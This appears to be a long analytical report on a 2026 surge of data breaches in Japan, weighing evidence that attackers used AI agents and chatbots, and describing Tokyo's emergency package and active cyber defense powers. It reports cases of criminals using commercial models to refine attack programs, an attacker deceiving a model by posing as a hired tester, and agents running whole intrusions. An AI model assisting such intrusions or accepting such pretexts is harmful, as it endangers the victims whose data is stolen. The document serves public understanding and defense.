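A customer database needs much less sorting because its columns already separate names from addresses and phone numbers, and an ordinary program can extract them. Most of the web-system thefts in Japan were of customer databases, so AI would have saved the thieves little work at this stage. Sending stolen files to a commercial chatbot also leaves a copy of the conversation with the provider, which can close the account and help the police.

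### Arrests in Japan

Japanese police have made several arrests in cases where the suspect used a chatbot. In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man from Kawasaki who had no background in computing but had used chatbots' answers to put together a program resembling ransomware. He had apparently not used it on anyone. A court gave him a suspended sentence that October.

In February 2025 the same force announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 over unauthorized access to the system of Rakuten Mobile, a phone company. The boys had bought other people's IDs and passwords online and used a program to try them on Rakuten's system. When a login worked, they signed up for extra phone lines in the customer's name and resold them. According to the police, the boys used ChatGPT to improve the program. They found the passwords, chose the company and arranged the sales themselves, and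 the scheme depended on customers having reused passwords from other sites.

The largest case involved the internet-café chain Kaikatsu Club, which disclosed in January 2025 that an intruder might have taken the details of about 7.3 million members. In December 2025, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka on suspicion of sending the chain's server millions of fraudulent requests, using a program he had refined with ChatGPT's help. He was reportedly a capable self-taught programmer.

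Of the three suspects, the skilled teenager did the most harm and the man with no skills did the least. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and police catch suspects in Japan far more easily than those abroad. But the cases fit OpenAI's description of people adding AI to methods they already knew. The language barrier is irrelevant to all three, since the suspects lived in Japan.

### How capable the models are in tests

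Developers often measure hacking ability with "capture the flag" contests, in which the player exploits a planted weakness to find hidden text. On one set of these problems, the best score by OpenAI's models rose from 27 to 76 percent within a few months in 2025, according to IPA's *AIセキュリティ短信 2025年12月号* (2026). Unlike real targets, each problem is self-contained and certain to have a solution. A real intruder may spend days on a system with no usable flaw.

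The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a more realistic exercise. The model attempts a whole attack on a simulated company network, moving from one machine to the next. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had done better than earlier models and completed most of the attack's stages.

The network had none of the active defenses that a well-run company would use to detect an intruder, so the institute said it could not be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system. That caveat is less reassuring for a company like GMO, which had left known weaknesses unfixed, or for a small business that does not monitor its network. Developers have released stronger models since April, so these results are a minimum for what the best models can do.

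These results also come from models working alone. A person who takes over when the agent gets stuck, as the attacker in Zhuhai did, may succeed where the model alone would fail.

### Which models criminals can reach

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Restricting access keeps most criminals out, but not everyone. IPA's *AIセキュリティ短信 2026年6月号* (2026) lists a case of unauthorized access to Mythos in April.

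In the documented cases, attackers mostly used products that anyone could buy, such as Claude Code, ChatGPT and Cursor. The companies that make these products try to detect misuse and can close accounts, but several attackers kept working for some time before anyone stopped them. A criminal who wants strong performance with little effort may accept the risk of being detected and losing a commercial account.

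The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The developer cannot read the prompts given to these copies or withdraw them. DeepSeek publishes its main models this way. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 says Chinese state-linked hackers favor DeepSeek because it performs well, costs little to run and has relatively weak limits on cyber work, according to BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026). They also use Western models when those are more useful.

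TeamT5 reported that these groups' attack activity had more than doubled after they adopted DeepSeek. The groups may have expanded for other reasons at the same time. Automated attacks can also be easier to detect, so the security company may have caught a larger share of them. Even so, TeamT5's comparison is one of the few attempts to measure AI's effect on the volume of attacks, and Sasaki had predicted an increase.

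Criminals also use underground markets to sell models built for misuse. Google says it has blocked attempts to copy Gemini's abilities by training another model on its answers. Sasaki concludes that developers' safeguards are necessary but can't be sufficient. An attacker refused by a careful company can try another supplier.

### The same tools in defenders' hands

A company that runs an AI penetration test on its own website has advantages over an attacker. It can give the model the source code and the network plan, and let the test run for days without worrying about getting caught.

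AI developers also give security companies special access. The first members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program include Socket, Semgrep, Trail of Bits and Calif, according to a notice published with Gooding (2026), *Cyberattacks Are Skyrocketing in Japan as Researchers Trace AI-Assisted Intrusions*. Calif reported the working attack on PHP.

The long delay in patching PHP illustrates the defenders' main difficulty, which is that people still have to agree on a fix and install it even when AI finds the flaw sooner. An attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. Companies that do not know who maintains their systems will gain little from learning about more vulnerabilities.

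Sasaki expects AI-based defensive products to stop many automated attacks. He is concerned about what happens after an intruder gets through. The victim has to call in investigators, tell customers and regulators, and negotiate with suppliers, and people still do most of this work. If attackers move faster while these conversations take as long as before, the victim has less time to act before the data is gone.

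Each target added to a large automated campaign is another chance for someone to notice it. Sasaki points to attacks on thousands of Ivanti remote-access devices in 2024 and 2025, which may or may not have involved AI. Defenders caught each wave within a month, and Google's Mandiant unit quickly published its findings. A company that discovers an agent in its network can likewise help other targets if it shares the details before the attacker reaches them.

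## Whether AI caused the rise

By late October 2026, researchers had found AI tools on several servers that attackers were using against Japanese organizations. Many press reports went further and treated AI as the explanation for the whole wave. They often ran together three claims that need different evidence:

- attackers used AI in some of the intrusions;
- without AI, there would have been fewer intrusions;
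- AI was the main cause of the rise.

One well-documented case would be enough to show that attackers used AI, and GMO's security arm came close to providing one on 19 October. *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”* (Tabuchi [田渕], 2026) reports that eight of the companies targeted from the system running Artex, the Chinese testing tool, had disclosed breaches in September and October. Trend Micro notes that GMO's team found Artex while tracing break-ins at Japanese companies. Because the team started from the break-ins, the link between the system and the victims is fairly strong, but the eight companies are not a random sample and cannot be used to estimate how many of the year's intrusions involved AI.

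Showing that AI led to more intrusions requires a comparison, such as how many companies the same attackers broke into before and after they adopted an AI tool. No such figures have been found for the attacks on Japanese companies. The closest is TeamT5's estimate that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their activity after adopting DeepSeek, but nobody has shown that those groups took the Japanese customer lists.

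At the 2025 rate, Macnica's count of web-system leaks would have grown by about 23 between 1 July and 6 October. It grew by 81, about 58 more than expected. AI was the main cause of that excess only if at least 30 of the leaks would not have happened without it. GMO's finding covers eight companies, some of which may fall outside Macnica's count, and it does not establish that the attackers would have failed without Artex. This evidence does not show that AI was the main cause, but it does not rule that out either, since investigators had examined only a few attackers' servers by 6 October.

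### What officials said

Prime Minister Takaichi told parliament on 8 October that the leaks were "making citizens anxious" and promised analysis and warnings. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026) quotes nothing from her about AI. On 26 October she said Japan would join global efforts to identify the attackers, Japan Today reported. On 6 November she cited an era of AI-generated attacks as a reason to respond quickly, but did not say how many intrusions AI had caused.

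Earlier, on 9 October, Masaaki Taira, who heads the cybersecurity headquarters of her party, the Liberal Democratic Party, raised the possibility of an AI-orchestrated "saturation attack", meaning more attacks at once than defenders can handle. The party then asked the government for a task force to strengthen defenses against AI, according to Martins. Neither article reports any evidence Taira gave for this possibility.

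In instructions issued on 9 October, the National Cybersecurity Office warned that AI was making vulnerabilities more complex, Stanciuc reported. In its paper of 26 October, the office said attackers might have used AI to research and breach targets. The alerts the office and the industry ministry issued on 9 October listed only conventional precautions, such as removing unused systems. That advice is not evidence against AI use, because an outdated server needs the same repair whether a person or an AI finds the flaw.

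The police had barely begun to combine their evidence. On 6 November, the head of the National Police Agency ordered a joint investigation of the large data leaks, according to すまほん!!'s *AIにはAIで対抗を。日本政府が推奨、サイバー攻撃「緊急対策パッケージ」* (2026).

No source has been found for the statement, associated with the G7 digital ministers' meeting of 20 October, that AI misuse partly drove the rise. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (Akinai 春夏冬, 2026) reports that the meeting covered AI security and the protection of young people online, and produced a chair's statement on AI security.

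### What security specialists said

The most detailed argument for AI's role in the rise came from Sejiyama and two specialists, Motohiko Sato of Itochu Cyber & Intelligence and Yosuke Hasegawa of Secure Sky Technology. According to Inoue (井上, 2026) in *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」*, they had seen no log or trace that proved AI use, but they thought AI use was harder to deny than to accept.

The three specialists based their argument on the amount of work the attacks required. Attackers used to rely mostly on stolen passwords and flaws in widely used software, because a flaw specific to one website takes work to find and may be useless elsewhere. In 2026 the specialists saw intruders search whole sites, trying one function after another until one returned data. They thought people could not realistically do this by hand on so many sites.

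How much this explains depends on how many intrusions worked that way. According to Sejiyama, victims of the 81 leaks announced since July blamed shared software in nine cases, passwords in four, and the site's own settings or access controls in three. The specialists' evidence of site-by-site searching comes from their own casework, and they don't say how many cases there were. Ordinary scanning programs can check thousands of sites for known flaws without AI. They are worse at detecting that an API wrongly returns another customer's address, so AI should make the most difference with flaws of that kind.

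Sejiyama was less cautious on television, where he said he had "no doubt" about AI use. He thought the attackers were probably using open-weight models, News On Japan reported.

Kazuhiro Nakanishi, who follows web security at Akamai, reached a similar view based on the attacks since about August. According to ITmedia NEWS' *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か* (2026), he said that nobody outside an incident can establish whether the attacker used AI, but that assuming they hadn't would be more unnatural. He said human attackers tended to try one serious flaw on many targets, while the recent attacks seemed to combine several minor weaknesses to get in. He added that AI can take minutes to write attack code that would take a person days or weeks.

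Nakanishi worked largely from companies' announcements, few of which explained the cause. His other argument, that attackers would be unlikely to ignore such a useful tool, makes AI use likely but doesn't show how large its effect was. Akamai and Macnica sell security products and services, so both gain if companies take the threat seriously.

The broadest claims appeared in press articles by Anderson and colleagues and by Taniguchi, which attributed the whole rise to AI.

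Some of the specialists Tabuchi interviewed between 6 and 9 October objected to this kind of explanation. Toshio Nawa, a visiting researcher at the Institute of Information Security, said the run of disclosures since September did not mean attacks had surged that month, because some notices concerned older intrusions or a shared contractor. He had found no grounds for attributing the cases to AI misuse or to a coordinated attack by one group.

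Hiroshi Kawaguchi, who runs a security consultancy, thought the attackers had probably used AI to research and attack many targets, but said there was "no evidence" of this. He put more weight on the victims' weaknesses, which had existed for months or years before anyone happened to exploit them. Another specialist, Sen Ueno, warned that blaming AI distracts from the real causes.

These interviews took place before GMO announced its findings on Artex. On 16 October, industry representatives were still saying that there was no conclusive forensic confirmation of AI use in Japan, according to Libertad Digital's *Una oleada de ciberataques impulsados con inteligencia artificial sacude a Japón* (2026). Artex and Trend Micro's findings a few days later weaken that objection for some attacks. They are much weaker evidence against Nawa and Kawaguchi's main points, which concerned the size of the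 rise and the condition of the systems.

*サイバー攻撃者がAI利用で｢手間｣を減らす* (Yoshikawa [吉川], 2026) takes a position between the two camps. It accepts that most of the weaknesses were old and familiar but argues that AI reduced the effort of exploiting them. Most of the specialists could agree with this. They differ more over which part to emphasize, and all of them would give a company much the same advice about what to fix first.

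### Why victims rarely see the AI

A web server usually logs the address a request came from, the time, the page requested and the result. An attacker's AI model runs on another machine, so its request for a customer record can produce the same log entry as a request from a person or a simple script.

Sejiyama advised companies to look for an unusually large number of requests from one address, a jump in error codes and attempts to open files that don't exist. These signs are good evidence that someone was probing a company's site. The company might suspect AI if the requests changed sensibly after each failure, but a skilled person with a good program can do that too. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may leave even fewer signs because, as Nawa pointed out, the activity resembles normal use.

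Attackers' own servers are much more informative. The three that Trend Micro analyzed held tools, scripts, target lists, results and command histories, which showed very different uses of AI. On the first, a system of AI agents handled the whole attack. On the second, people planned the work and used AI to help make tools. On the third, the only traces of AI were in the tools' code. Removing the AI would presumably have stopped much of the work on the first server but little on the third, even though all three cases could be called "AI attacks".

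If an attacker uses a commercial AI model, the provider may be able to see the prompts, the account and the times of use. The prompts may be misleading, because attackers lie about what they are doing. In the Mexican case, according to Sasaki, the attacker pretended to be looking for vulnerabilities as a hired tester or for a reward. If the attackers of Japanese companies ran open-weight models on their own machines, as Sejiyama suspects, no provider has a record.

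An investigator could tie AI to a particular breach by matching the times and addresses in the victim's log with the commands in the AI agent's history on the attacker's server. A full history would also show whether the agent found the way in or a person took over at the difficult point. The matching is impossible if the victim deletes its logs after a few weeks. The police could obtain both sets of records by seizing a server or a suspect's computer, but much of the equipment is likely to be abroad.

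### The rival explanations

Explanations of the rise can be tested, at least roughly, by what they predict about its timing, its victims and the attackers' methods.

| Explanation | Timing | Victims | Methods | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI made attacks cheaper | A rise as capable tools spread | Sites of every kind, including ones with little worth stealing | Varied, often specific to one site | Good on victims and methods; timing untested |
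| A widely shared software flaw | A jump soon after attackers learn of it | Users of the same product | The same technique each time | Explains some cases; no single flaw accounts for the wave |
| Ransomware growth | Gradual, from before capable AI | Organizations that cannot afford to stop work | Encryption and ransom demands | Explains part of the wider rise, but not the web-system leaks |
| Neglected systems | Slow growth as systems age | Organizations that do not maintain them | Known flaws and weak passwords | Good on victims; does not explain July |
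| Stolen passwords | A rise after passwords go on sale | Companies named in the sale listings | Logins that look normal | Four confirmed cases; possibly many more |
| Imitation after successful extortion | A rise soon after a publicized success | Companies similar to the first victim | Threats and ransom demands | Weak |
| Fuller reporting | A jump after official warnings | More minor and older cases | No change | Explains part of October, little of the summer |

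The best evidence that AI contributed to the rise is the change in victims. Thieves used to concentrate on online shops with credit card numbers, but by 2026 they were also breaking into systems as minor as library catalogues. A library's list of borrowers is a poor target if each attempt takes hours of skilled work, but becomes worth trying for if an attempt takes very little effort. Automation without AI would have the same effect, but it existed long before 2026.

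The timing of the rise is harder to explain by AI misuse. Attackers had already used Claude Code against about 30 organizations in September 2025, but the rise in Japan did not come until July 2026. Stronger models may have spread in the meantime, or someone may have packaged them in tools that were easier to use. A record of when attackers first installed Artex would help to explain the delay.

Victims attributed nine of the leaks to shared software flaws, but such flaws could have caused far more. Their share would be 11 percent if they caused none of the 65 unexplained cases and 91 percent if they caused all of them. The victims' announcements are therefore consistent with almost any view of how much these flaws contributed. Sejiyama's casework narrows the range somewhat, because the attackers tried many kinds of weakness and Sejiyama found no previously unknown flaw in shared software.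 The PHP flaws became known too late to explain the summer's leaks.

Ransomware added nearly as many incidents as web-system leaks did, even though its percentage increase was small. Macnica recorded 239 ransomware attacks from January to October 2026, about 49 more than expected at the 2025 rate. Its count of web-system leaks, which ended on 6 October, was about 55 more than expected at the 2025 rate. The leaks came faster, however, and were still accelerating when the count ended.

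The ransomware figures have also more than doubled since 2021, growing by roughly 15 percent a year or more, so much of the 26 percent rise in the daily rate in 2026 could be part of that earlier trend. Criminals may have used AI in some of these attacks, but the longer trend can be explained without it.

Neglected systems are a long-standing problem, so they can't explain a sudden rise by themselves. Neither can Japan's large savings or its place in technology supply chains, which Anderson and colleagues say attract hackers. But neglect does affect how many attempts succeed.

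AI's share of the intrusions is hard to state because a single intrusion can depend on both AI and poor website maintenance. Suppose, as a made-up example, that attackers try 1,000 websites and get into the 5 percent that have a usable flaw, which is 50. AI then lets them try 4,000, and they get into 200. Without AI, there would have been 150 fewer intrusions, or 75 percent. If the websites had been properly maintained and only 1 percent had a flaw, the attackers would have got into 40 even with AI, which is 160 fewer, or 80 percent. Both percentages are correct, and they add up to more than 100 because many of the same intrusions are counted in each.

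The stolen-password explanation has support from a strong claim by Motoki Nishio, one of Tabuchi's interviewees, that login details for almost all the victim companies had gone on sale shortly before the attacks. How much this supports the explanation depends on how many similar companies had login details on sale but suffered no intrusion. If most large companies' passwords are always for sale somewhere, the pattern is only weak evidence. If few are, stolen passwords would be a serious rival to the AI explanation, although an attacker could also use AI to test the passwords.

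Imitation of earlier high-profile attacks fits the evidence less well. The attacks on Asahi and Askul came in autumn 2025, but the web-system leaks did not increase until July 2026. Few of the known victims reported an extortion demand, and much of the stolen data was worth little. Companies that paid quietly would be missing from this evidence, so it doesn't rule out imitation. The attackers seem to have reused successful methods on several targets, since Sejiyama found some of the same source addresses in different cases.

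Nawa's point about disclosures may explain part of October's jump, but the summer increase came before the official warnings.

### The language barrier and other countries

If AI contributed mainly by removing the language barrier, attacks should have risen faster in Japan and South Korea than in English-speaking countries, where most foreign criminals could already write in their victims' language. Testing this would require counts from 2025 and 2026 that use the same unit in each country, and none have turned up. The Japanese commission's figures include suspected leaks affecting a single person, so they can't be fairly compared with a foreign total that has a higher reporting threshold.

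Individual cases show only that the problem was not confined to Japan. South Korean President Lee said that AI appeared to have played a part in hacks of the country's banks, according to an article Martins links to. Trend Micro notes that CrowdStrike, an American security company, found an unidentified attacker using Artex against South Korean financial firms. According to Libertad Digital, South Korean investigations pointed to advanced models developed in China.

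*世界で相次ぐサイバー攻撃、AIの恐怖が現実に* (Tsuchimoto, 2026) reports that cheap attacks with AI agents also occurred in the United States. By December, some security companies had so many requests for help that they were turning victims away, according to a Reuters report summarized in Codebook's *AIによるサイバー攻撃急増受け、被害者からの支援要請断るセキュリティ企業も* (2026).

Even a faster rise in Japan and South Korea would not prove the language explanation. The two countries are neighbors, and attackers used at least one of the same tools in both, so a single group working in the region could raise both totals for reasons unrelated to language. A similar rise in the United States or Britain would count against the language explanation, but not against the idea that AI made it easier to search websites for flaws.

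Macnica's counts of Japanese incidents allow a rough test of whether language had been the main obstacle for attackers. If it had been, ransomware, which involves long negotiations, should have grown faster than leaks from web systems. Instead, the daily rate rose 26 percent for ransomware and 85 percent for web-system leaks.

The dates don't fit well either, because chatbots could write good Japanese well before July 2026. Phishing reports grew by about 40 percent between 2023 and 2024, which is closer to what the language explanation predicts.

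## What the Japanese government did at home

The government started planning for AI-assisted attacks before leaks began to climb in July. On 14 May 2026, the cybersecurity headquarters of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) warned in *国家安全保障戦略等改定や日本成長戦略策定に向けた提言* (自由民主党, 2026) that attackers were adopting AI and that state-backed groups were working with criminals. On 18 May, ministries adopted a package of measures for operators in 15 infrastructure sectors. Their main concern was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

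The May package is called Project YATA-Shield. YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the Yata mirror, one of Japan's imperial treasures. According to the health ministry's slides, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* (厚生労働省), the government wanted operators to patch newly found flaws quickly, starting with those that posed the greatest risk. The financial sector would go first, followed by other sectors.

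In June the government released a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan, the guideline for its AI policy. The plan was only six months old, but ministers thought AI had advanced too fast to leave it unchanged. The draft highlighted the growing risk of cyberattacks that exploit AI, again with models like Mythos in mind, and proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. It still needed public comment and cabinet approval. Because the draft came before the summer's leaks, it is evidence of what the government feared but not of what caused the leaks.

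On 31 July Takaichi told ministers to strengthen their response to advances in AI and to prepare for new cyber defense powers that would start on 1 October, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Disclosures of unauthorized access peaked just as those powers took effect.

### The party's warning and the October meeting

On 9 October, the LDP's Masaaki Taira declared a "state of emergency in cyber space", a political warning that gave the government no extra powers. Martins reported that he was speaking at an emergency meeting of the party's cybersecurity headquarters, and that the party then called for a task force on AI defenses.

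Two weeks later the party took more detailed proposals to Takaichi, including a response headquarters run from the prime minister's office and a study of whether the state should use data from communications inside Japan, according to Akinai's (春夏冬, 2026) *自民サイバー戦略本部、高市首相に提言*. The communications minister said the same day that he would respond to the five proposals addressed to his ministry with a study group and a budget request.

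Takaichi convened her ministers on 26 October and gave them instructions in her closing remarks, which the Prime Minister's Office published in full. She told every minister to quickly collect information from companies attacked in the industries they oversee, whether or not those companies ran infrastructure, and pass it to the National Cybersecurity Office. They were also to bring forward checks of their own ministries' systems using advanced AI. Ryosei Akazawa, the economy minister, was to speed up mock attacks by expert testers and expand help for small businesses. Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for cybersecurity, was to persuade more security companies to share what they knew. Takaichi did not mention a new headquarters in the remarks.

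She added that once the government understood how an attack worked, it would choose among all its options, including disabling the attackers' servers. She gave ministers until the end of the following week to produce an emergency package.

### The package of 6 November

Ministers approved the package after the cabinet released the money for it that morning. The 9.959 billion yen came from the government's reserve fund for unforeseen needs, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府、サイバー対策に予備費約100億円 デジタル庁分の9割は不正アクセスを受けたGSS向け* (2026).

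Jxck, a web developer who blogs under that name, gives the finance ministry's breakdown in *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身* (2026):

| Purpose | Billion yen |
|---|---|
| Equipment for the police's cybersecurity work | 4.1 |
| Security of the Digital Agency's systems | 3.8 |
| AI-assisted checks for flaws in important systems of government and similar bodies | 2.0 |

The last two lines, about 58 percent of the total, protect the government's own systems. Most of the Digital Agency's share, 3.45 billion yen, goes to a work platform used across ministries. The agency had disclosed unauthorized access to that platform in September. None of the three lines directly funds help for companies. The 10 billion yen that press reports called a package was the first money released, and Takaichi told the finance minister to look for funding for the rest, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

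The package has four parts: taking basic precautions, including with AI; gathering information and investigating attacks; responding to attacks; and helping victims and limiting further harm.

In the first part, ministers acknowledged that many of the recent victims or their contractors had neglected basic measures by leaving known vulnerabilities unpatched, setting up websites wrongly or taking too little care when building apps. The privacy commission is to revise its data security guidelines, with a target of January 2027, and businesses are to delete personal information they don't need. Deletion most directly addresses the Times Car case, which exposed images of licenses belonging to people who had left the service years earlier. Ministers also planned to promote identity checks with the chip in the My Number card, according to FNN's *「サイバー救援隊」を政府が新設へ* (2026). A company that reads the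 chip has less reason to collect a photograph of the card.

### The new teams

Much of the press coverage concerned the teams of specialists. Several have similar names and jobs, and few were operating by early December.

| Team | What it does | Who staffs it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Top gun" team | Tests systems with mock attacks, using AI | Expert testers at IPA, under the economy ministry | Due by the end of November; launch unconfirmed |
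| Outreach team | Approaches organizations that may be at risk | A few dozen people in the National Cybersecurity Office | Began on 27 November |
| Public-private cyber rescue squad | Helps victims with their first response | Government and private specialists | Not yet operating; secretariat due early in what remained of the fiscal year to March 2027 |
| Joint response team | Responds to attacks that threaten national security or the wider economy | The National Cybersecurity Office, the ministry for the victim's sector, police, Defense Ministry and Self-Defense Forces | Not yet operating; due in the same period |
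| Fast forensic force | Preserves logs and other evidence at the start of an investigation | Police | Planned; start date not stated |
| Help service for small businesses | Provides a first response, with recovery and backup help to be added | Private security companies | Operating since the 2021 fiscal year; expansion planned |

ABC News reported that the economy ministry would set up the top gun team. The ministry placed it in IPA. IPA is to supply advanced AI models and check that the people it recruits can be trusted, which is sensible because they will learn how to break into other organizations. The team will run some tests itself, train testers at private security companies, lend them an AI test environment and develop tools.

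Akazawa had announced this team on 23 October, before the ministers met. Its members will look for weaknesses in defenders' systems. On 27 October he said that he did not intend the team for active cyber defense, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *経産相、IPAにホワイトハッカーチームを11月中に設置へ AIで模擬攻撃し弱点探す* (2026). The police and the armed forces will deal with attackers' servers.

The outreach team is meant for vulnerable organizations. The cybersecurity office studies recent attacks and decides whom to approach, so a company doesn't have to ask for help or know it is in danger. Furukawa said the team would look for suspicious emails and system failures and ask whether anyone was checking for vulnerabilities and managing them (*国家サイバー統括室に「アウトリーチ・チーム」発足*, 日本時事新聞, 2026). It will also coordinate threat hunting, which means searching a network for signs of an intruder already inside. ENEOS Power took a week to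 learn of its intrusion, so an earlier search could help in a similar case.

The government has not said publicly how it chooses organizations, whether they can refuse, or how a company can confirm that a caller is from the cybersecurity office. The last omission is awkward because the government warned in its 9 October instructions, according to Stanciuc, that attackers had posed as people defending against cyberattacks.

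The rescue squad will come only if a victim asks and the government judges the need especially urgent. The joint response team also needs the victim's consent. It brings the police, the ministry and the military together, partly so that a company does not have to answer the same questions several times during a crisis.

Jxck expects that an ordinary online shop would most likely get help from the existing service for small businesses. About 10,900 companies had adopted that service by March 2026, according to IPA's *サイバーセキュリティお助け隊サービス（新類型）実証事業* (2026). That is well under one percent of Japan's more than three million small and medium-sized businesses.

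The police's forensic force has received less attention than the others, but it could help most in finding out what attackers used AI for, because it would copy victims' logs before anyone deletes them.

### How active cyber defense works

Parliament passed the two laws behind active cyber defense in May 2025, although an Associated Press report carried by ABC News described it as "legalized in October". In her July instructions, Takaichi named two parts that would start on 1 October 2026, the power to enter and disable attackers' servers and a council through which the government and companies share information. Infrastructure operators' duty to report attacks began the same day. The 2025 legislation set a later deadline, in November 2027, for the power to collect communications data.

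The government designed the scheme mainly to counter state-backed attacks, and protecting customer databases was a lesser concern. Examples in the National Cybersecurity Office's slides include Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China that hid in infrastructure on Guam, and the thefts from Japan's space agency between 2021 and 2024.

If a server in another country is directing an attack on a Japanese power company, the government first has to find that server. It can learn of it from the power company's report, security companies or allied governments. Once the communications powers are in use, the government will also be able to examine traffic that a company agrees to share. Without such an agreement, it will be able to copy traffic passing through a telecoms carrier's equipment if an independent commission approves in advance.

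The second route covers only communications with a sender or recipient abroad, so it excludes an email from Osaka to Tokyo. Software has to filter the data the state has copied before any analyst sees it. The software keeps technical data connected with attacks, such as internet addresses and commands sent to machines, and deletes the rest, including the text of messages.

Officials who find the server still need legal authority to enter it. The second 2025 law changed the rules for the police and the Self-Defense Forces. Police officers specially designated by the head of the National Police Agency can act if leaving the attack alone could cause serious harm to people's lives, health or property. They normally need the commission's approval first, but if there is no time, they can act and notify the commission afterwards. If the server is abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister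 before acting.

The police usually respond to cyberattacks. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to act with them if an attack comes from abroad, is highly organized, and threatens computers that matter to the state or to essential services. The Self-Defense Forces must also have skills or information that the case requires. An attack on a clothing shop's membership list would be very unlikely to meet these conditions.

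The officers may enter the server through a flaw or with a password they have obtained. They confirm it is the right machine, then stop or delete the attack program or change the settings so that the attacker loses control. A private company that did the same would risk committing unauthorized access under the 1999 Act, which is why GMO had to ask the government to act. The public does not know whether officials acted.

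The commission reviews operations afterwards and reports to parliament every year. It has a chair and four members, whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. Because it usually approves operations in advance, it will often be reviewing decisions it helped make. The annual report to parliament offers a second check, but it will probably contain few details because the government will want to keep its methods secret.

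These powers could help most against attackers who depend on a few servers that are hard to replace. They are less promising against the roughly 1,000 suspected attack servers that investigators found in the autumn, because an attacker who loses a rented server can copy the tools to another within hours, and the flaw in the victim's website is still there. Entering a server might still give investigators its target lists and command histories, which could help the outreach team decide whom to warn.

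### Secrecy of communications

Article 21 of Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and telecoms law applies that protection to carriers. The protection covers even records of who contacted whom. Opponents of the 2025 legislation argued that copying traffic in bulk intrudes on this right before any filter has run. The government replied that it needed only technical data, that the filter was automatic, and that an independent commission would supervise it. Parliament also added a clause about respecting the secrecy of communications.

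The first reply holds only if the filter works as designed, which outsiders can't test. The limit to foreign traffic was easier to check, but there is now pressure to loosen it. Attackers often rent or hijack machines inside Japan, and traffic from those machines to a Japanese victim never appears to cross the border. In October the LDP proposed a study of domestic data, presumably partly for this reason. On 6 November Takaichi told Furukawa to consider amending the law to strengthen information gathering. She also asked for a way to let the cybersecurity office detect and analyze suspicious traffic to private companies, as it already does for government bodies.

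Four days later, Furukawa said the government was only about to start considering whether to include purely domestic communications, according to *国内で完結する通信を分析対象にするか「これから検討」* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Any such change would need a new law and a new justification, because the government had defended the original scheme partly by pointing out that it excluded domestic messages.

The government consulted on its basic policy for the law in November 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, only nine of the 114 comments concerned the handling of communications data, while 40 concerned how the state would organize and analyze information. These numbers are a poor guide to public opinion, however, because most of the 38 respondents were organizations and parliament had already settled the main question.

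Ministers also want to speed up discussion of forcibly blocking access to websites that display stolen personal data, according to *Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches* (2026). To block a site, an internet provider has to check where all its customers are connecting, including those who never try to visit it. ITmedia NEWS's *サイバー攻撃への緊急対策、「トップガン人材」チーム設立へ 予備費100億円支出* (2026) notes that this conflicts with the constitution. Japan had a similar debate in 2018 over websites with pirated manga, and the government dropped its plan for a blocking law after its expert panel failed to agree.

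The case for blocking is stronger this time, because stolen identity data can harm people who did nothing more than open an account. But many ransomware groups put their leak sites on Tor, a network that hides which site a user is visiting, so ordinary blocking by an internet provider would not stop Tor users. Blocking could keep curious members of the public away from copies on the open web, but the criminals most likely to misuse the data would still get it.

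### Mistakes on foreign servers

Attackers rarely use machines registered in their own names. The server directing an attack may belong to a clinic that doesn't know it has been hacked, and if Japanese officers delete the wrong program, they could shut down the clinic's appointment system. A cloud company may also reassign an internet address soon after an attacker leaves, so an address the attacker used on Monday could belong to an innocent business by Friday. If the server is abroad, the country where it is located may regard the entry as a violation of its sovereignty even if the officers make no mistake.

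The government says that officers may do only the minimum necessary and that consulting the foreign minister keeps operations within international law. It has argued that international law can excuse entering a computer system in another country when a state faces a grave and imminent danger and has no other way to protect itself. That argument is plausible for stopping an attack that is about to cut off a city's electricity, but much weaker for recovering a stolen customer list, since the thief may already have copied it elsewhere.

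The emergency procedure exists because an attack may finish before the commission can meet, but officials are most likely to target the wrong machine when they decide in a hurry. AI-assisted attacks would give them more reasons to use the procedure.

### Money and staff

Ten billion yen is a small sum for this problem, given that Park24 alone booked a loss of 5.5 billion yen over Times Car. But the money covers only the government's immediate needs, and ministers are still working on the rest.

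Staffing may be the tighter limit. Furukawa said the outreach team would have only a few dozen people because it sits inside the cybersecurity office. He said a larger team would be difficult anyway because the organizations it visits need people to receive it. If 30 people worked in groups of three and spent a week with each organization, they would reach about 500 organizations a year. By comparison, the privacy commission received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October.

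His point about the hosts is reasonable, but it also shows the problem with much of the package: the organizations that most need help often have nobody who can act on it.

The new teams will also compete for the same specialists, because IPA, the police, the cybersecurity office and the rescue squad all need people who can investigate an intrusion. Private companies need them too, and already employ most of them. Jxck, who broadly welcomed the package, wrote that it was still unclear what skills each team would have or how much help it would provide.

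### Which measures concern AI

On 26 October the cybersecurity office said that attackers might be using AI, and on 5 November it warned businesses that this was highly likely. In their package the next day, ministers blamed neglected systems and added that AI now lets attackers exploit such systems quickly and on a large scale.

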